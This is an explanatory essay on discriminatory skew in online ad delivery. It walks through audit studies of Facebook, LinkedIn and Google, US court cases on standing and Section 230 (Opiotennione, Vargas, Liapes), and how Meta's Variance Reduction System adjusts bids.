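
Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs mostly to men, possibly because its software correctly predicted who would click. Platforms defend skewed audiences by arguing that they deliver ads according to relevance, so a skew reflects who is interested in an ad or qualified for what it offers. In 2021 a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in".

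### The case for relevance

Each slot holds only one ad, so someone who sees a dispatcher ad and has no interest in the job misses a more useful one. The software also predicts interest from each person's own behavior, so a woman who often reads about freight may see dispatcher ads that a man with other interests never sees. This is arguably fairer to individuals than aiming for a fixed proportion of men and women.

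Small employers have the most to gain from showing ads to the people most likely to click. Suppose the freight company has $300 to spend and pays $10 per thousand impressions, so it can buy 30,000. If all of them go to people like Alex, who click 1.2% of the time, the company gets 360 clicks. If half go to people like Alex and half to people like Robin, who click 0.8% of the time, it gets 300. At one application for every 20 clicks, that is 15 applicants instead of 18. A large employer can make up the difference by spending another $60, but a small one may not have the money.

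Some skews also follow from qualifications. An ad for experienced nurses that reaches experienced nurses will reach mostly women, and American law lets employers insist on skills that a job really requires.

In its 2023 paper on fairness, Meta concedes part of the argument against the relevance defense. It distinguishes predictions that are wrong about a group from predictions that are accurate because past injustice has shaped what people look for and click on. Correcting errors helps with the first problem but won't necessarily remove the differences in the second. David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, told The Markup that software can mistake older Black women's circumstances for their preferences, then apply those supposed preferences to the next user who resembles them.

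An auction can also magnify a difference in interest, so the skew in an ad's audience can be larger than that difference, contrary to the implication of the relevance defense. Suppose predicted click rates are spread evenly from 0.8% to 1.6% among men and from 0.4% to 1.2% among women, and the dispatcher ad wins whenever the prediction is above 1%. The average man is 1.5 times as likely to click as the average woman. But the ad wins the auctions for three-quarters of the men and a quarter of the women, so it reaches three men for every woman.

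### Two employers, the same qualifications

In the University of Southern California experiment that The Intercept reported, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether qualifications could explain the skews in Facebook's ad delivery (*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, 2021). They advertised pairs of real jobs that need about the same qualifications, at employers whose workforces differ in their mix of men and women.

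| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (women hold as few as 14% of technical jobs) | Netflix (women hold 35% of technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 18% of sales staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% of sales staff at jewelry stores) |

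Anyone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can probably deliver groceries for Instacart. If a platform sorts people only by qualifications, the two ads should reach the same mix of men and women. If the Instacart ad reaches a larger share of women, something else is affecting who sees the ads, such as a record of who has clicked on similar ads. As in the 2019 experiment, the paired ads had the same targeting and ran at the same time.

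The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They used lists of about 800,000 to 950,000 North Carolina voters, roughly half of them women, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts. The ads had neutral wording and showed a company logo or office. Each ad had a $50 budget and was set to find people likely to act on it. On each platform, the researchers ran every pair of ads with three different lists, which gave nine comparisons.

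LinkedIn reports the county but not the sex of the people who saw an ad. The researchers therefore listed only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred viewers' sex from their location, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race.

For each pair, they tested whether the gap between the two audiences was larger than chance would produce:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

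Here p₁ and p₂ are women's shares of each ad's impressions, p is their share of both ads' impressions combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. If there were no real difference between the ads, Z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. For example, if women account for 55% of one ad's 1,000 impressions and 45% of the other's 1,000, Z is about 4.5. With only 100 impressions each, Z is about 1.4, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

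On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap in the share of women who saw the ads, and the ad for the employer with more women always reached the audience with more women. For the sales jobs, the Z-statistic was 11 or more, which would mean a gap of at least about 14 percentage points if each ad had 3,000 impressions.

On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons crossed the threshold, and only just. Even with no skew at all, there is a 37% chance that at least one test in nine will do so. (The paper's account of this result contradicts itself. It calls the direction of the skew unexpected, but describes more women seeing the jewelry store's ad, which is what the researchers had expected.)

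The method found no skew on LinkedIn, which makes its finding of skew on Facebook more convincing. The LinkedIn result also suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without reproducing the makeup of existing workforces, and so that the skew on Facebook was avoidable.

LinkedIn may still have had a small skew that the test missed. To protect privacy, it hides the county when an ad reaches two or fewer people there, which made 31% to 44% of impressions unusable in the runs for which the researchers published a breakdown. In one of these runs, women made up 49% of the usable impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That gap is in the expected direction, but with fewer than 500 usable impressions per ad, only gaps of about 6.5 points or more would reliably have counted as significant. The gap between Nvidia and Netflix was half a point.

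The two platforms' ads also differed slightly. On Facebook, the driver and sales ads borrowed phrases from the job descriptions, while LinkedIn's had generic headlines. This probably doesn't explain the contrast, because Facebook also skewed delivery of the software ads when they had generic headlines.

If the paired jobs require the same qualifications, then qualifications cannot explain the skew on Facebook. That assumption is easier to accept for delivery drivers than for software engineers at a chipmaker and a streaming service. The experiment does not rule out a difference in interest, since women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. Korolova told The Intercept that users' past behavior could have caused the skew. If so, she argued, Facebook "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" to serve its own business interests.

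An employer who asks a platform to show its ad to likely applicants has arguably asked for some of this sorting. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook experiment with the goal set to reach, which means showing the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine comparisons were still statistically significant. This suggests that the employer's choice of goal can increase the skew but is not its only source.

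The test assumes that impressions are independent, but they are not if one person sees an ad several times. This matters little when Z is 11 but makes results near the threshold less certain. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extends these audits to race.

### Women who clicked more and saw less

The science career ad that Lambrecht and Tucker studied is better evidence about users' interest, because women saw it less than men did even though they clicked on it more often. Lambrecht and Tucker also ran a similar ad in the United States on three other platforms.

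| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 44% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Google display ads | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 44% | not available | not available |

(The Google share leaves out the 13% of impressions that went to people whose sex Google did not know.)

Men saw the ad more often than women on all four platforms. On Facebook and Google, a lack of interest among women can't be the reason. On Instagram it might be, but men saw the ad six times as often as women and were only about twice as likely to click. The women's click rate on Instagram is also based on about four clicks, so it is not a reliable measure of their interest.

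The evidence for price as the cause is less direct. On Facebook, the careers website paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents each. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that women's clicks cost a tiny fraction of a cent more, and quotes Tucker saying such differences can add up. The published study has a better explanation of how price could still be the cause, which is that the average leaves out the expensive auctions the website lost.

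Facebook's suggested bids are more informative, because they estimate what an advertiser would have to offer to win. They averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men. The premium was about 1 cent at ages 18 to 24, where men saw the ad 15% more often than women, and about 10 cents at ages 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often. The match is not exact, because at ages 45 to 54 men saw the ad 37% more often although the premium was only about 3 cents.

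The campaign paid about $0.59 per thousand impressions among women on Twitter and $0.71 among men, which fits the price explanation less well, although these averages also leave out the auctions it lost.

If price is the main cause, the skew on Facebook reflects how much shops want women as customers and has little to do with women's interest in science careers. The relevance defense doesn't cover that. But price cannot explain the gap between the Domino's and Instacart ads, so correcting for price alone would not remove every skew.

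Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the ad because its rules did not allow employment ads to exclude either sex.

### Credit ads that leaned toward men

Most audits of ad delivery concern jobs. A team at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the doctoral student Sara Kingsley, also examined credit in *Auditing Digital Platforms for Discrimination in Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2020). The researchers collected 141,063 ads that had run on Facebook between October 2019 and May 2020 instead of buying their own. They used machine learning to sort the ads into categories such as housing, employment and credit, then compared the audiences Facebook reported for them.

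VentureBeat reported that ads for credit cards, loans and insurance went disproportionately to men, by 57.9% to 42.1%, although more American women than men use Facebook. It also reported that 64.8% of job ads and 73.5% of housing ads reached more women than men. The wording suggests that all these figures are shares of ads, not of the people who saw them. If so, 57.9% of the credit ads reached more men than women.

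Women could have seen more credit ads in total even though most of the ads leaned toward men. Suppose six credit ads each reach 1,000 people, 60% of them men, and four others each reach 5,000 people, 60% of them women. The first six reach 3,600 men and 2,400 women, and the other four reach 8,000 men and 12,000 women. Women make up 55% of the total audience, counting people once for each ad they see. Women could also have seen more ads of all kinds, since there are more women on Facebook and the job and housing ads leaned toward women.

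Unlike the paired experiments, which used ads that researchers wrote, this design shows what happened to real ads. But it can't show why those ads reached the people they did. Lenders may have chosen mostly male audiences, since the data start before Facebook began enforcing its new targeting rules in December 2019. Some advertisers evaded the rules even after that, and The Markup (2021) found credit card ads that companies had limited by age. A lender could also have reached mostly men without intending to, by building a Special Ad Audience from a mostly male customer list or by picturing only men, as many trucking firms do in their job ads.

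The sample is also unusual because the ads came from Facebook's archive of political ads, which held some credit ads only by mistake. The study therefore doesn't establish that Facebook credit ads in general were shown disproportionately to men.

VentureBeat notes that American women have slightly better credit scores than men on average, so creditworthiness is unlikely to explain why women saw fewer of the ads. A difference in interest might explain it, and the study cannot rule that out because it did not measure who clicked. The figures also combine good loans with bad ones, and seeing fewer ads for expensive loans would not harm women.

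### Google, from 2015 to 2026

Researchers asked similar questions about Google before most of the work on Facebook. *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online* (Spice, 2015) describes an experiment in which a Carnegie Mellon team created simulated users and recorded the ads Google showed them. Significantly fewer female users than male users saw ads promising help in getting jobs that paid over $200,000. Simulated users have no careers or ambitions, so real differences in their interests can't be the cause. But the researchers could not tell whether the advertisers had chosen to target men, other advertisers had outbid them to reach women, or Google's software had caused the difference.

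Imana and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's correction in a recent audit of opportunity ads. The newest audit, Corpus and Koenecke's *Into the Unknown* (2026), concerns Google. They worked with a state government agency that advertised a website offering advice and grants to people starting a business. These ads are not for jobs or credit, and American discrimination law doesn't cover them, but a grant can serve the same purpose as a loan. The agency wanted to reach equal numbers of men and women, because women own only 39% of American businesses.

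The agency's contractor ran two campaigns on Google Search for 31 weeks in 2024. They had the same keywords, text and average budget, and differed only in their goals. The first was set to maximize clicks on the ad, and the second to maximize "conversions", which meant further clicks on useful links within the website. Among viewers whose sex Google had inferred, men accounted for 55.0% of impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second.

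In the first campaign, men were more likely than women to click on the ad. In the second, women were marginally more likely than men to see the ad and go on to use the site. So there was a reason for the software to favor men in the first campaign and a slight reason for it to favor women in the second. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that this may explain the difference, but they could not see Google's bids. If they are right, a platform can't defend a skew simply by saying that it shows ads to the people who are most interested, because who is most interested may depend on what the advertiser asks the platform to count.

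The 55% figure is a skew toward men only relative to the state's population, which is about half male. People who search for business terms may be mostly men, and the study mentions an estimate that 58% of users are men. Relative to the people searching, the first campaign might not have skewed toward men. But that would not explain why the two campaigns reached different audiences.

The agency then tried to correct the imbalance by splitting its budget equally between campaigns aimed at men and at women, which Google's rules for job, housing and credit ads would have forbidden. In the single-sex campaigns set to maximize clicks, men accounted for 49.9% of spending but 52.2% of impressions, because women cost more to reach. These figures imply a difference of about 10% per impression.

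Campaigns aimed at one sex also exclude everyone whose sex Google can't infer. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately, so the agency added them to the men's campaign in some periods and to the women's in others. This was cheaper than excluding them, but in the click campaigns men's share of impressions fell only from 55.0% to 54.7%. To reach men and women equally without leaving anyone out, the agency would have had to spend more than half its budget on women and keep adjusting the split as prices changed.

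## Two women who never saw the ads: the question of personal injury

Researchers can show that an ad reached fewer women than men without identifying any woman who was harmed as a result. But anyone who sues in an American federal court must have standing, which requires an injury that is concrete (it really exists) and particularized (it affects that person individually). The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it.

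Neuhtah Opiotennione and Samantha Liapes both sued over Facebook ads they had never seen. Both had used Facebook hoping to see such ads, but advertisers had aimed them at other people. Opiotennione sued landlords in federal court over apartment ads and lost because the judges found no personal injury. Liapes sued Facebook in California state court over insurance ads, and an appeals court let her case go ahead.

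### The renter who was over 50

Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., was looking to rent an apartment in 2018 and early 2019. Several property managers advertised apartments in the area on Facebook, but only to people aged 50 or younger. The ads showed a picture, a short description and a link, and did not mention age. She found nothing suitable and bought a home in 2019.

After learning of the age limits, she sued nine companies. Her lawyers accused industry leaders of paying Facebook "to categorically withhold their ads from older people", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit accuses property managers of ageist Facebook ads* (2020). An executive at the parent company of one defendant replied that the suit had "absolutely no merit". Because the Fair Housing Act does not cover age, she relied on local laws in Washington and in Montgomery County, Maryland.

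A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the suit in July 2021. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025). The appeals court did not decide whether the age limits were legal.

The court pointed out that millions of Facebook users never saw the ads, including many younger people whom Facebook's software did not pick. Opiotennione's lawyers therefore argued that she was injured because she did not have the same chance of receiving the ads as younger people. The court replied that a discriminatory rule does not by itself injure everyone it disfavors. If it did, anyone outside the targeted groups could sue, and Opiotennione had no closer connection to the landlords than anyone else her age.

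Opiotennione might have had standing if the landlords had turned her away. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black woman sue after a landlord's employees falsely told her that no apartments were available, even though she was a tester with no plans to rent. Opiotennione had not asked the landlords for anything. She had looked for their apartments only by scrolling through her News Feed, and did not claim to have tried Google, apartment search sites or Facebook's own search function.

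The court also thought it speculative that she would have seen the ads without the age limit. The landlords had narrowed their audiences in other ways, for example to people interested in pets, luxury goods or the property site Zillow, and Facebook's software then chose who within those audiences saw the ads. This reasoning would help almost any advertiser, because the platform always makes the final choice and a person the advertiser excluded can rarely show that the platform would have picked them.

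The court found that even if she had been denied the ads, she could still get the information, because the ads linked to the buildings' websites, where anyone could find the rental details. Her claim of stigma failed because she had not seen the ads and because they did not express a preference about age. Black readers had been able to sue over housing ads that suggested a racial preference, but they had read those ads themselves.

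### A loss that nobody can claim as their own

The argument that harmless misses add up counts losses across a whole group, but a federal court counts only the plaintiff's own loss.

Suppose that 100,000 people over 50 are looking for an apartment, and that a landlord's ad would have reached 5% of them without the age limit. The limit then deprived 5,000 people of a chance to see the ad, but each of the 100,000 can show only a one-in-twenty chance of being among them. The Supreme Court has recognized that an accident that hurts thousands of people injures each of them individually, so a large number of victims does not by itself rule out personal injury. But accident victims know who they are, while these apartment seekers don't know which of them the ad would have reached.

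A person excluded from many ads is much more likely to have lost something than a person excluded from one. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland described a complaint about ads for dozens of apartment complexes. Suppose that four landlords each ran nine ads, and that without the age limits Opiotennione would have had an independent 5% chance of seeing each one. She would then have had an 84% chance of seeing at least one of the 36 ads, but only a 37% chance of seeing at least one from a particular landlord. The age limits would very probably have kept her from seeing an ad, but she could not have shown which landlord was responsible.

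Facebook and the landlords held the real figures, and the case ended before she could demand them. The figures alone would not have saved the case, because the court also relied on the information being available elsewhere.

### Whether an unequal chance is itself an injury

The ACLU and three other civil rights groups had urged the court to define the injury differently. Their *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2021) relied on a 1993 case about city contracts in Jacksonville, Florida. The Supreme Court held there that when a barrier makes it harder for one group to get a benefit, a member of the group can sue without showing that they would otherwise have got it. The injury is "the inability to compete on an equal footing". On this view, nobody needs to identify the 5,000 people who would have seen the ad, because the age limit put all 100,000 at a disadvantage.

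The Fourth Circuit replied that the Jacksonville rule had kept contractors from competing for certain contracts. Opiotennione could have rented any of these apartments, and had said that the landlords would have accepted her. She was disadvantaged in hearing about the apartments, not in applying for them. This difference is real, but it can be small in practice because apartments go quickly.

Her complaint also alleged that the exclusion had lengthened her search. The civil rights groups argued that a longer search is an economic loss, as the Supreme Court had accepted in *Havens* for an organization that helps people find homes. The Fourth Circuit said that she had not shown any harm from having to find the information elsewhere. The Swedish job board trial suggests that some such harm can occur, though it concerned jobs rather than housing.

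The groups argued that other sources of information did not excuse the landlords. They compared the age limits to a restaurant that served Black customers only at the kitchen window, which was discriminating even though those customers could still get a meal. The customers at the window knew how the restaurant was treating them, but people whom an ad excludes usually don't know they are being excluded. The trial judge had reasoned that users could learn of the age targeting only by clicking a small three-dot symbol on the ad, and the groups pointed out that people who never received the ad had no symbol to click.

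The landlords had also asked the trial judge to consider their advertising as a whole, as Target and UPS did when they defended age limits on job ads. The groups replied that running other ads for other age groups would make matters worse, because discrimination against one person does not cancel discrimination against another. Under the argument that misses add up, by contrast, skews in opposite directions can offset each other. If each exclusion is an injury, the total number of ads a demographic group sees doesn't matter, and millions of people can sue over an ordinary campaign, which the Fourth Circuit would not accept.

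### The side-by-side search

Rosemarie Vargas had better evidence that something had happened to her personally. A disabled woman of Hispanic descent raising two children alone in New York City, she looked for a home from August 2018 to April 2019. She searched Marketplace, Facebook's section for listings, but found no ads for housing in Manhattan, where she wanted to live. In early 2019 she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search. The friend got more ads for housing in the places Vargas preferred, including ads that Vargas did not get.

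Vargas and several others sued Facebook for offering tools that let housing advertisers exclude protected groups. In 2021 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, partly because Vargas could not identify any ad she had missed. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Facebook demolishes housing ad discrimination suit*, the judge called her complaint a "generalized grievance". She also had not specified whether the ads her friend saw were paid, and only paid ads used the targeting tools.

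In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision by two votes to one. The majority saw no sense in requiring Vargas to name ads that she claimed Facebook had hidden from her. They thought it plausible that at least one of the missing ads was paid, because Facebook carried so much paid advertising. She could bring the case without proving this yet, though she would lose if she could not prove it later. Judge John Owens dissented, noting that Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored", so Vargas could have specified which kind her friend saw. He added that there might have been no suitable housing on Facebook.

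The Fourth Circuit distinguished Vargas from Opiotennione in a footnote, because Vargas had asked for something and got less than her friend did. Vargas won even though only Opiotennione, who lost, could identify ads that had excluded her.

One paired search is weak evidence of discrimination, because the two women probably differed in their past behavior on Facebook and a single comparison cannot rule out chance. The search linked the injury to Vargas personally, but it did not show what caused it.

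This test would also be hard to run on ads in a News Feed, where people do not search for anything. Two friends scrolling side by side will see different ads even if nobody has discriminated against either of them. People who miss ads in their feeds are therefore the least able to show the kind of personal denial that the Fourth Circuit looked for.

### Insurance ads that went to younger people or to men

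Liapes was 48, used Facebook regularly and had no life insurance. She wanted to learn about policies from ads in her News Feed. An ad from the insurer Ladder went only to people aged 25 to 45, so she did not see it. Ads from Health IQ went only to men aged 30 to 64, and ads from National Family Assurance only to men aged 30 to 49. Her age fell within both ranges, so only her sex excluded her. She also missed eight ads for car insurance or for services that compare its prices.

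The March 2019 settlement covered housing, jobs and credit, so it did not stop insurers from targeting by age and sex. The ACLU (2023) made this point in a brief supporting Liapes. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that entitles everyone to full and equal service from businesses. Courts have interpreted it to cover age.

In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal held in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* that Liapes had described a real injury. She used Facebook, which knew her age and sex. She was ready to apply for insurance and, she alleged, qualified for it. Insurance offers can change or expire, so people who saw the ads had an advantage over her.

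| Plaintiff | How she looked | Could she name ads she missed? | Did the appeals court find an injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opiotennione | Scrolled through her News Feed | Yes | No |
| Vargas | Searched Marketplace beside a friend | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Liapes | Waited for ads in her News Feed, then visited insurers' websites | Yes | Yes |

Liapes's experience was much closer to Opiotennione's than to Vargas's. She had run no comparison, and she had found information on the insurers' own websites, which the Fourth Circuit would probably have counted against her. But state courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, and California courts interpret standing under the Unruh Act broadly.

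Another case suggests that this mattered more than the choice of defendant. Opiotennione had also sued Facebook in a federal court in California over ads for financial services, and in October 2020 the judge found that she had not shown an injury. Liapes's lawyers had brought a federal suit with the same claims as her state case, and they continued the state case after the federal one failed. That federal suit was apparently Opiotennione's.

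Liapes also had to show intentional discrimination, because a worse effect on women or older people is not enough under the Unruh Act. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral, but the court disagreed because Liapes alleged that they used age and sex directly. Advertisers had to set an age range and choose which sexes to include, and Facebook advised in its training material that a business with mostly female customers consider excluding men. The lookalike tool also used age and sex when matching people to a customer list.

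Liapes made the same allegation about delivery, that Facebook's software relied heavily on age and sex when it chose who saw an ad, even if the advertiser had excluded nobody. She cited research on skewed delivery, including a finding that matches the one by Ali and colleagues in 2019. The court held that such evidence could help prove intent. Facebook's wish to show people relevant ads was no defense, because a business cannot justify sorting customers by sex on the ground that it is profitable.

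The court had to take her allegations as true at this stage, but the research does not establish the most important one. Ali and colleagues could not see whether the software used a person's recorded sex or only behavior correlated with it. If a platform has removed age and sex from its predictions, a claim under the Unruh Act becomes much harder to bring, and Robin would probably not have one.

### Why Section 230 did not protect Facebook

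Facebook also relied on Section 230, arguing that insurers had written these ads and it had only published them.

The law does not protect a company that helped create or develop the unlawful content. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for people renting out spare rooms, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to decide which listings people saw. The court held that the law did not protect that part of the service.

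The California court found little difference between that site and Facebook's ad tools. Liapes objected to who received the insurance ads, not to their wording, which was lawful. Facebook had a large part in determining who received them. It collected users' ages and sexes, built the menus that let insurers exclude people, and delivered the ads accordingly.

The Ninth Circuit had reasoned in the same way in Vargas's case and rejected three of Facebook's objections. Facebook said it did not make users state every characteristic, such as whether they had children. The court thought that inferring these things without asking made Facebook more responsible for the result. Facebook also argued that advertisers did not have to exclude anyone, but the court replied that users of Roommates.com had not had to either. Finally, Facebook said it offered the same tools to all advertisers, and the court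 answered that it had specifically promoted them to housing advertisers.

Vargas's case concerned tools that advertisers used to exclude people. In Liapes's case, the California court also held that the delivery software made Facebook more like a developer of content, because the software used protected characteristics to decide who saw an ad. The California court published its decision, but the Ninth Circuit did not publish its decision in Vargas's case as precedent, so other courts need not follow it.

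### Criticism and later cases

*Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objects that insurers routinely charge different prices for life insurance by age and sex. It also doubts that anyone would look for insurance by waiting for ads on Facebook. ICLE (2023), a law and economics research center, urged review of the decision, arguing that some correlation between ad delivery and protected characteristics is probably inevitable when a platform runs so many auctions. Burtch and colleagues found routine sorting in Meta's own tests, which supports that prediction, but the Unruh Act does not make correlation alone unlawful.

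A later case makes it harder to sue advertisers over how a platform delivers their ads. In October 2025 a California appeals court rejected a Facebook user's suit against Woodbury University. According to *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiff had alleged that Facebook's software discriminated regardless of the audience the advertiser chose, so the court concluded that Woodbury had not helped Facebook to discriminate. A person excluded by delivery alone would have to sue the platform.

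Federal judges have since drawn finer distinctions about what Section 230 protects. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, decided two cases about fraudulent investment ads on the same day. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), another post on Goldman's blog, Seeborg held in *Bouck v. Meta* that Section 230 did not protect Meta where its AI tools had allegedly written parts of the ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta* he held that it did protect Meta's software for spreading ads that the fraudsters had written themselves. He dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because federal securities law barred the claims.

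Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* concludes that Section 230 protects a platform that targets an audience but not one that changes the ad. Liapes would have lost under that rule, but the cases can be reconciled. A fraudulent ad is unlawful because of its false claims, whoever sees it, whereas an insurance ad shown only to men is allegedly unlawful because of its audience, so a platform that helps choose the audience contributes to what makes the ad unlawful. Seeborg distinguished Liapes's case from *Bouck* in a similar way. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* claimed that Meta had targeted them by race or national origin, and he held that the Unruh Act did not apply because they had received the ads rather than being excluded from them.

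In a Massachusetts case about Instagram's effects on children, Meta has argued more broadly that choosing "to whom" to publish is part of being a publisher. On that reading, Section 230 would cover every decision about an ad's audience. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that the state's highest court saw some support for this view in earlier cases but refused to dismiss the suit.

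On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in cases about social media that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not immunity from being sued. A defendant generally cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects an ordinary defense. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology news site, criticized the ruling because he sees the law's main benefit as ending bad cases early. A longer case gives people who never saw an ad more opportunity to get evidence about who did, most of which the platform holds.

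### Older Californians against Google

The reasoning in Liapes's case has also been applied to Google. Richard Haynie and Constance Adler Galloway sued the company in California because insurers and banks had used its tools to aim ads at younger people. On June 11, 2026, a state trial judge let the suit proceed under the Unruh Act. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Google in the case, reports that the judge rejected the Section 230 defense partly because Google knew its tools could be misused for housing, job and some financial ads and had restricted them for those ads, but not for the ads in this suit.

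The foundation objects that this punishes a company for policing itself. The objection has some force, since courts have previously held that a website does not lose its protection by knowing about unlawful content. The reasoning in Liapes's case avoids this problem because it depends on what Facebook did rather than what it knew.

Google asked a state appeals court to overturn the order, and business groups supported Google in August 2026. In its *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives examples of age targeting that seems harmless, such as a pharmacy that advertises shingles vaccines to people over 50. But a vaccine recommended for people over 50 has a connection to age that many bank accounts lack. The Chamber also cites a study in which online display ads became 65% less effective at changing what people intended to buy after European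 privacy rules limited the data behind them, but those rules restricted much more than the use of age. The court in Liapes's case left open whether public policy could justify age targeting because Facebook had not raised that defense, and Google is now raising it.

The Unruh Act sets damages of at least $4,000 per violation, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove any loss, which avoids the difficulty of showing what one missed ad cost. But the damages may be far larger than the harm. If a million older Californians each missed one ad, the minimum would be $4 billion. If each lost 20 cents on average, as Robin did in the dispatcher example, their total loss would be $200,000.

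## United States v. Meta: correcting the audience ad by ad

The federal government can enforce the Fair Housing Act without identifying a renter who missed an ad. In August 2018, an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook on the department's own initiative. On March 28, 2019, HUD issued a formal charge of discrimination covering both the targeting options Facebook gave housing advertisers and the way its software delivered their ads.

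Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, and the two sides then negotiated for three years. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed both a lawsuit and a settlement, so no judge ruled on whether Meta had broken the law. The court approved the settlement six days later.

Reuters (2022) reported the government's claim that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target people by features such as race, religion and sex. The Justice Department also made a claim about ad delivery, which went further than the earlier settlements had. It alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into the software that predicts which ads are relevant to them, and that as a result the people who saw housing ads differed by sex and race from the people who were eligible to see them.

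Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. The sum was trivial for a company of its size, and the other terms mattered more. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to bring each ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The two sides agreed on targets for the system in January 2023. Without that agreement, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court.

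The lawsuit covered all seven characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, but the settlement requires Meta to balance ads only by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity.

### How VRS measures an audience

Meta's system is the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. "Variance" is Meta's word for an ad's skew relative to its eligible audience.

VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days:

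eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to eligible members of the group ÷ ads of any kind shown to the whole eligible audience

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question:

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use Facebook and Instagram more. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an apartment ad, and in the past month each man saw 400 ads and each woman saw 600. Women are half of the eligible people, but their eligible ratio is 60%. Meta has more chances to show the ad to people who scroll more, so this baseline is easier to meet than an equal split. But a group that spends less time on the platforms can see fewer housing ads without Meta counting that as a skew.

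The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so moving 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men would make each group's share match its eligible ratio. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced impression counts twice, once in the group that received too many and once in the group that received too few.

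Meta takes people's sex from what they report in their profiles. It uses their surname and ZIP code to estimate which of four racial groups they belong to (Black, Hispanic, white or everyone else). The estimate combines census figures on how common a surname is in each group with figures on who lives in the area. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to an individual.

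### How VRS changes a bid

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Meta employees, describes how the correction works.

VRS does nothing while an ad collects its first batch of impressions. It then estimates the ad's variance and, in later auctions, decides whether to multiply the ad's bid by a number above or below 1. After each further batch, it measures the variance again. With this change, the auction formula becomes:

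total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality score

Meta later extended VRS to job ads, so the freight company's auctions can illustrate how it works. The company's ad was worth $0.16 in Robin's auction and lost to a rival worth $0.20. Suppose the ad has reached too few people like Robin, and VRS applies a multiplier of 1.3. The ad is now worth $0.208 and wins. In Alex's auction the ad was worth $0.24, and a multiplier of 0.8 would reduce that to $0.192, so Alex would no longer see it.

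These multipliers are invented. Timmaraju and colleagues chose the real higher multiplier to be just large enough to lift a housing ad to the top in about 40% of past auctions. The real lower one would have sent it to the bottom in about 85%. VRS is therefore much better at keeping an ad from people who have seen it too often than at getting it to people who have seen it too little.

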